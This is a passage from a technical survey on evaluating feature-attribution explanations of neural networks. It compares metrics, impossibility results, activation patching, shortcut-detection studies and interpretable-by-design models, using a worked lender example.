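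| Method | Faithfulness correlation (high is good) | Monotonicity, alerts passing | Maximum sensitivity (low is good) | Entropy (low is good) | Analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.42 | 60% | 0.362 | 3.03 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 64% | 0.025 | 2.47 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 74% | 0.177 | 2.17 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 78% | 0.001 | 2.26 | 0.68 |

DeepLIFT ranks first in every column except entropy, where it is a close second, so it wins unless nearly all the weight is on entropy. SHAP and integrated gradients tie for second place if the assessor adds up the ranks in all five columns, but integrated gradients is second alone if the assessor leaves out the last column.

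That column measures plausibility. The study calls it "reliability" and treats five features chosen by the university's security analysts as the correct answer, although the network may have learned to use others. A companion measure gives the share of each explanation's weight that falls on the analysts' features. DeepLIFT's average is 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25, although a share should lie between 0 and 1. That average is not worth including in a verdict, because a few alerts probably produced enormous ratios. The formula divides by the sum of the attributions, which can be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel.

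DeepLIFT's lead over SHAP is also surprising, because the study computed SHAP with the DeepSHAP software, which extends DeepLIFT. Different baselines could account for much of the gap, in which case the comparison reflects the settings as much as the methods.

A checklist can also compare networks. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, kept the explanation methods fixed and changed the training. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving a high probability to the right class. Supervised contrastive training teaches it to represent images of the same class in similar ways, and a simple classifier then uses those representations. Triplet training does this by comparing each image with one from its own class and one from another. These are the results for Grad-CAM heatmaps on photographs from 50 classes:

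| Measure | Ordinary | Supervised contrastive | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Similarity after slight noise (high is good) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Similarity between two classes (low is good) | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Entropy (low is good) | 10.20 | 9.70 | 10.07 |
| Top pixel inside the object (high is good) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Network accuracy | 89.2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |

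Supervised contrastive training improves the scores for faithfulness, stability and sparsity, but its heatmaps differ less between classes and the network is 3.3 percentage points less accurate. The checklist provides no way to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses. The decision is easier on a second dataset of small images, where accuracy falls by only half a percentage point and the deletion area improves from 0.37 to 0.27.

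Arrighi and colleagues caution that the heatmaps of ordinary networks may be no less faithful than those of contrastively trained networks, which tend to cope better with unfamiliar inputs and so may make the removal test more reliable. The similarity scores may also have a common cause. Compact heatmaps share large blank areas, which could make any two of them look alike, whether they differ by a little noise or by class.

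The researchers consider the plausibility results too noisy to interpret because the top-pixel scores have standard deviations of 0.36 to 0.47. But a yes-or-no score that averages 0.84 has a standard deviation of about 0.37 regardless of the number of images. The spread is therefore no reason to dismiss the gap between 0.84 and 0.67, and judging that gap requires a significance test. The paper's closing paragraph lists plausibility among the main benefits of contrastive training, but its scores do not support that claim.

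### Scores that depend on the data

A threshold that works on one dataset may be useless on another. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change in the output. The models were logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, so the exact figures may not hold for neural networks, but some of the causes of the differences between datasets also apply to them.

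Entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features in the dataset, partly because the maximum entropy rises with the number of features. A rule that entropy must stay below 1.4 would pass every possible explanation of the example network, but few explanations of a dataset with 93 features, the average in the study. A threshold should therefore apply to normalized entropy.

Whether any explanation method clearly beat the others depended on the faithfulness metric. Among models with an F1 score between 0.70 and 0.75, and on cases that all the models got right, feature ablation scored 0.91 on one metric, KernelSHAP 0.45 and LIME 0.20. On another metric, a deletion test where lower is better, they scored 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50. Pereira and colleagues suspect that the first metric favours feature ablation because both use similar perturbations.

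They also found that KernelSHAP's faithfulness averaged 0.45 on cases that every model in the same group got right and 0.46 on cases that every model got wrong. A good explanation score is therefore no evidence that the prediction is correct, so a lender cannot use the checklist to find wrongly refused applicants.

### Whether metrics rank methods alike

The assessor's choice of metric would hardly matter if all the metrics for a criterion ranked the methods in the same order. Two projects from before 2025 examined this on a large scale. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström et al., 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool that tests the metrics themselves. A good metric's scores should barely change after a minor disturbance to the input or the network, and should change clearly after a disruptive one. MetaQuantus can test for both without knowing the correct explanation,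 but a metric can pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein and colleagues (2024) built LATEC, a benchmark with 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics. They varied the types of network and data, which produced 7,560 combinations, and found a high risk that conflicting metrics would make rankings unreliable.

Saifullah and colleagues reported more encouraging results for some metrics in October 2026. Five of their faithfulness metrics, including faithfulness correlation and sufficiency, ranked the methods in much the same order. The rankings also changed little whether they removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the features, so testing one level may be enough. Three of the sparsity metrics agreed moderately, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.66, but effective complexity had little or no correlation with them.

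Infidelity and the rising-score test of monotonicity agreed with none of the other faithfulness metrics. The monotonicity test usually returned a fail because a little noise can break a steady rise, and infidelity gave almost every method nearly the same score. Saifullah and colleagues judged both unsuitable for their networks. Including them in an average would mostly have added noise.

Agreement between metrics is weaker evidence when they share their settings. Saifullah and colleagues used the same baselines and feature groups for the metrics as for the explanations. This makes the comparison uniform, but it probably helps methods such as occlusion, which replaces features with those baselines and came out best overall. The researchers used examples as well as ranks to choose occlusion over raw attention and integrated gradients, which had similarly consistent results. They preferred occlusion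 partly because integrated gradients scattered its weight across the whole document.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) show in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* how much a stability score can depend on the measure used to compare explanations. They studied explanations of a network's uncertainty instead of its prediction, and one of their networks estimated wine quality from 11 measurements, so it was not a classifier. They reran each explanation with different random seeds and compared the results. For SHAP, the runs had a cosine similarity of 0.96 but a rank correlation of 0.005, so an assessor could report almost perfect stability or almost none, depending on the measure.

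The entropy scores explain the contradiction. SHAP's entropy was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 features, so it gave all the features nearly equal weight. Two such lists have a cosine similarity close to 1, even though the order of the features is random. SHAP also had the best score for stability under small input changes, probably for the same reason. As with C, an explanation that contains very little information can be very stable. Rank correlation is the relevant measure for a reader who wants the main reasons.

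### What to fix in advance and publish

An assessor who chooses the settings after seeing the scores can produce almost any verdict, because settings can change the winner. In the example network, raising only the size of the input changes in the stability test, from 0.1 to 0.8, moves A from last place to second. The rank totals become 7.5 for A, 9.5 for B and 7 for C.

The assessor should write down the following before computing any scores:

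- The version of the network, the cases to explain and the score to explain.
- The baseline for the explanations and the replacement values for the removal tests.
- The kind and size of input changes, and the number of repeated runs.
- The number of features the user will see, and the rule for breaking ties.
- The controls, which should include a random ranking and a fixed explanation like C.
- The gates, thresholds and any weights, with the reason for each.
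- What happens if every candidate fails.

Some settings need a trial on real data, but the assessor can still choose them by a rule that does not depend on the candidates' scores. Saifullah and colleagues, for example, picked the baselines that disturbed their networks least. Such trials are best run on cases that the final assessment does not use.

The published record should include every candidate's score on every test, with the failures and the controls, so that readers can apply their own weights even if the assessor calculates a total. The spread between cases matters as much as the average, because each applicant receives a single explanation, which may be much worse than the average.

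Full tables also let outsiders catch mistakes that a combined score would hide. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, LIME's average sensitivity for the most accurate models was 0.374 on correctly predicted cases, but its maximum sensitivity was 0.344. An average cannot exceed the maximum of the same numbers, so the two metrics must have used different altered inputs or different scales.

The verdict should specify the use it covers. For the lender, the verdict could be that explanation A, with a baseline of zeros, correctly predicts what happens when an applicant corrects x2 and x3 together, but understates the effect of correcting either one alone.

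## What a passed checklist shows about transparency

Suppose explanation A passes the lender's gates, comes out the same on every run and makes sense to applicants. The lender might then call the network transparent, which could mean any of three things:

- Behaviour: the explanation predicts how the score responds to the changes that the assessor tested.
- Mechanism: the explanation shows the steps by which the network computes the score.
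- Oversight: people can notice when the network is wrong and do something about it.

| Criterion | Behaviour | Mechanism | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal tests | Direct evidence for the tested changes | None | None alone |
| Weight randomisation | Excludes explanations that ignore the network | Shows that the trained weights matter, but not how | None alone |
| Stability across repeated runs | Shows that the result is not sampling noise | None | Indirect, since people need the same answer each time |
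| Sparsity | None | None | Indirect at most |
| Monotone network | Shows which way the score can move | None | Lets people predict a direction without an explanation |
| Tests with people | None | None | Direct evidence for the people and task tested |

### Behaviour beyond the tested changes

Passing the checklist supports the claim about behaviour only for the kinds of input change that were tested. Suppose the second term of the example network, f(x) = 3·x1 + 2·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1) + 0·x4, is replaced with min(2, 4·max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)). The two networks have equal scores on each of the 16 inputs whose features are all 0 or 1. They therefore have the same Shapley values at (1, 1, 1, 1), which are (3, 1, 1, 0), and the same results on every test that sets features to 0. But if x2 alone falls from 1 to 0.9, the original score drops to 4.8 and the new one stays at 5, so an applicant cannot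 learn from Explanation A whether a small improvement would help.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that satisfy the efficiency rule and a simple form of the linearity rule. This form requires that if the score is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

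The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

Now suppose a user sees a feature's attribution and must decide whether the score rises or falls with that feature near the input. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all the networks where it rises, and sensitivity the lowest across all those where it falls. Then

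specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. The proof keeps the network's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its behaviour further away to give the attribution any desired value.

A one-feature model shows how an attribution can be a correct comparison with the baseline but misleading about which way to change the feature to raise the score. Let f(x) = x² − x, explain the score at x = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is 0 and the average baseline score is 0.64, so the attribution is −0.64. But the slope at x = 1 is +1, so raising x raises the score.

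Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the family a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and report that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. This range holds only under a condition on the baseline's average that their printed statement omits. An average of zero satisfies the condition, but with n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.8, which does not satisfy it, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

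The theorem is a worst-case result, and attributions may work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, seven of them for classification. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence because each feature was a single pixel, and changing one pixel rarely has much effect.

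SHAP can still be useful to the lender despite these experiments. With a baseline of zeros, the lender asks what happens when x2 and x3 are set to zero. The theorem does not cover this change, and A gives the correct result. For other changes, the researchers recommend running the network on the changed inputs. If each random trial has at least a probability p of revealing that a feature matters, the probability that n trials all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. In their example with ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the network's output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the tester needs a short list of features to test.

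*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker test. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone left possible. SHAP fails even this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, but passes if the user knows a limit on the depth. It fails because the SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can change its predictions on inputs that share none without affecting either. These SHAP results concern trees and additive models, not neural networks.

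Günther and colleagues' results on gradients apply to differentiable functions in general. A gradient is uninformative even if the user knows a limit on how steep the function can be, because the slope could change completely just beyond the input. It becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how quickly the slope changes. A ReLU network has no such limit, as explanation B's jump from (3, 2, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 0, 0) showed. Günther and colleagues suggest giving users information about the model's robustness along with the explanation. This is a good reason to report stability results to users instead of keeping them in the assessor's file.

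Developers can also build models whose explanations look harmless regardless of what the models do, so passing a checklist is weaker evidence of transparency when the developer being audited controls both the model and its explanations.

### Looking inside the network

The following network gives the same score as the example network for every possible input:

g(x) = 3·x1 + 2·(x2 + x3 − 1) + 2·max(0, 1 − x2 − x3)

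The internal steps of g differ from those of the original network. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network's non-linear unit outputs 1 and contributes 2 of the 5 points, while in g the non-linear unit outputs 0 and the linear part contributes those 2 points.

The Shapley formula contains only scores, so both networks have the same Shapley values. The networks also get identical results on the removal, sparsity and monotonicity tests. DeepSHAP uses the internal steps and sometimes gives different attributions for equivalent networks, but its output is one number per input feature, and nobody could reconstruct the steps from those numbers.

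The difference does not matter to an applicant, who gets the same decision either way, but it does matter to a developer who modifies the network. Switching off the non-linear unit lowers the original network's score to 3 and leaves g's score at 5.

Activation patching can tell the networks apart. The tester copies an internal value from the network's run on one input into its run on another and records the effect on the output. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes it among the methods for studying circuits, which are groups of internal units and connections that together carry out part of a computation. In the example, the tester can take the non-linear unit's value at the baseline and insert it into the run on (1, 1, 1, 1):

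| Network | Unit's value at (1, 1, 1, 1) | Value inserted from the baseline | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

This is evidence about mechanism that no test of inputs and outputs can provide. But the 7 comes from a combination of internal values that no applicant could produce, because the network g never scores above 5 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1. Removal tests have the same problem with unrealistic inputs.

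A proposed circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness tests. The tester can measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the circuit instead of for input features, and the result again depends on what replaces the removed values.

Large networks require another step because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express the internal values as a few active features from a large set. In *Position* (July 2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues object that developers must choose the autoencoder's sparsity and design without a formal account of how these choices affect what the features explain. They also cite work in which simpler methods steered a model's behaviour better. That evidence comes mainly from language models. For a classifier, circuit analysis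 is worth adding when the question is about mechanism, but the explanation must still pass the faithfulness gate.

### Finding a shortcut nobody has named

Oversight often depends on noticing a fault that nobody suspected. Researchers can test this by training a network to use a known shortcut and checking whether explanations reveal it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. Networks that switched less than 10% of the time served as controls.

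The researchers then compared each heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two heatmaps are identical, and two random images score close to 0.

| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
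| Dogs | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, and on the dog photographs the plain gradient's score was higher for the networks that ignored the tag. A developer with such a heatmap would still need to add or swap the tag to find out whether the network used it. The study did not test SHAP.

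If the developer doesn't know about the tag and inspects only images without it, no heatmap can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps for such images between tag-reliant networks and controls, and concluded that the methods would not alert anyone to the tag. The similarities are hard to interpret, since two separately trained controls might also differ, but the developer would still have no way to see the tag in these heatmaps. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

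Some shortcuts are global properties of an image, such as colour, so a heatmap cannot meaningfully highlight them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses heatmaps to show that some parts of its bird classifier rely on the water in the background, but leaves out two datasets because their shortcuts are global.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Answers ranged from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might use a spurious signal and others did not. These are the median answers for classifiers that did use one:

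| Explanation | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only the group that had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty classifier. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it only helps someone who already has a suspicion.

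*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied how strongly a network relied on a shortcut by planting a patch in a growing share of training images. As the share grew, more of the top 10% of highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. But the researchers knew where the patch was and tested images that contained it.

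*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a shortcut at 11 rates from 0% to 100% and measures reliance at each rate s as

Δ(s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on images with the shortcut at rate s

It then checks whether the attributions given to real concepts change with Δ(s). This tests whether an explanation tracks the degree of reliance, which is more demanding than comparing a faulty network with a sound one.

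Searching whole datasets may help find shortcuts that nobody suspects. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* notes that most analyses examine one image at a time, without a statistical test. Its own method compares image regions across networks, so nobody has to name a suspicious region in advance. A developer would still have to judge whether a region that stands out contains a shortcut or a real sign of disease.

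The most useful test for a checklist is to plant a shortcut in a copy of the assessor's own network and give the explanations to their intended users without mentioning the shortcut. If the users miss it, the explanations may still be faithful, but the team has no basis for claiming that they reveal hidden faults.

### Networks that people can read directly

Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding these problems by using models that people can read without a separate explanation, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

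Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model that imitated its scores and included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS might use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race, rather than race itself. Correlation is also why conditional SHAP values give credit to the unused feature x4 at the example bank.

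Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on carefully prepared data with meaningful features. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

This is a strong case for the lender in the example to try a simple model first. The argument that explanations must be wrong is less convincing for attributions. It depends on the assumption that an explanation is meant to replace the model, whereas A is meant for a narrower question and can give an exact answer to it. Readability also has limits, as Lipton's example of a linear model with thousands of features showed. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is harder to define for images, where deep learning has made the largest gains, though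 she thinks some forms can be built in without losing accuracy.

A neural network can itself be readable by design. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, trained one to detect pupils who game an algebra tutor, for example by guessing or extracting answers from hints. Training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, so each filter becomes a pattern of up to three consecutive actions. The network learns only these patterns, and it flags a pupil if any of them matches.

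The final network has 132 patterns. Its kappa, a measure of agreement with expert labels in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.319 on new data, compared with 0.330 for 13 patterns that an expert had helped write. The network learned none of the expert's patterns, and its own averaged 12 conditions, while the expert's averaged about five. The pattern that triggered a decision is a faithful explanation of it, but a teacher might struggle to understand 132 patterns of that length. Pinto and Paquette suggest testing this with people. The network has a single convolutional layer and uses features that experts designed, so the result offers little guidance on networks that classify X-rays.

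### Partial explanations as evidence

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model and cannot reliably reveal spurious correlations. They argue that these explanations can still help people predict the model's behaviour, make better decisions and justify them. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024) in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the black-box system alone. The radiologists with heatmaps were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones.

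That is direct evidence of better oversight in one task. The fraud-analyst study found no reliable gain in accuracy, so each new use needs its own evidence of benefit. Hatherley and colleagues also note that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, yet people rely on them. The comparison between experts and classifiers is limited, because a doctor can ask a colleague a follow-up question but can't ask one of a heatmap.

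*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives a more useful reply to Rudin. Scientists learn from simplified models when they know where the simplifications are inaccurate, and users could treat explanations the same way. A checklist can supply that knowledge. For example, the lender states that A understates the effect of correcting x2 or x3 alone, so the reader knows where A is unreliable.

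Many users lack this information. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Twenty-six had found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful, but 15 did not know how to check their quality, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, while ten cited rigorous research. The sample is small and may overrepresent people who like explanations, but the survey shows that people can find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is true.

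The paper also used a language model to classify the claims in 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. It found that 77% proposed new methods, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included user studies. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. For example, a heatmap may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, without helping her decide what to do next. They propose treating sparsity and stability as hypotheses about what helps in a particular task, and testing them with people before using the scores as substitutes for such tests. Their own checklist for research papers has five items: a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable faithfulness test, a concrete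 application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting.

One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. One reply is that deep learning's improving predictions gave a clear signal of progress, and explainability has no such signal. The planted-shortcut experiments could provide one for a single task, since the researcher knows the right answer and can count how many people find it.

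Oversight also requires someone with the power to act. Thirteen of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a domain expert may see a fault but lack the authority to retrain the model. A doctor who notices that a network relies on a corner marker can overrule one diagnosis, but the next patient's X-ray will go through the same network unless the hospital can report the fault to the developer or stop using it.
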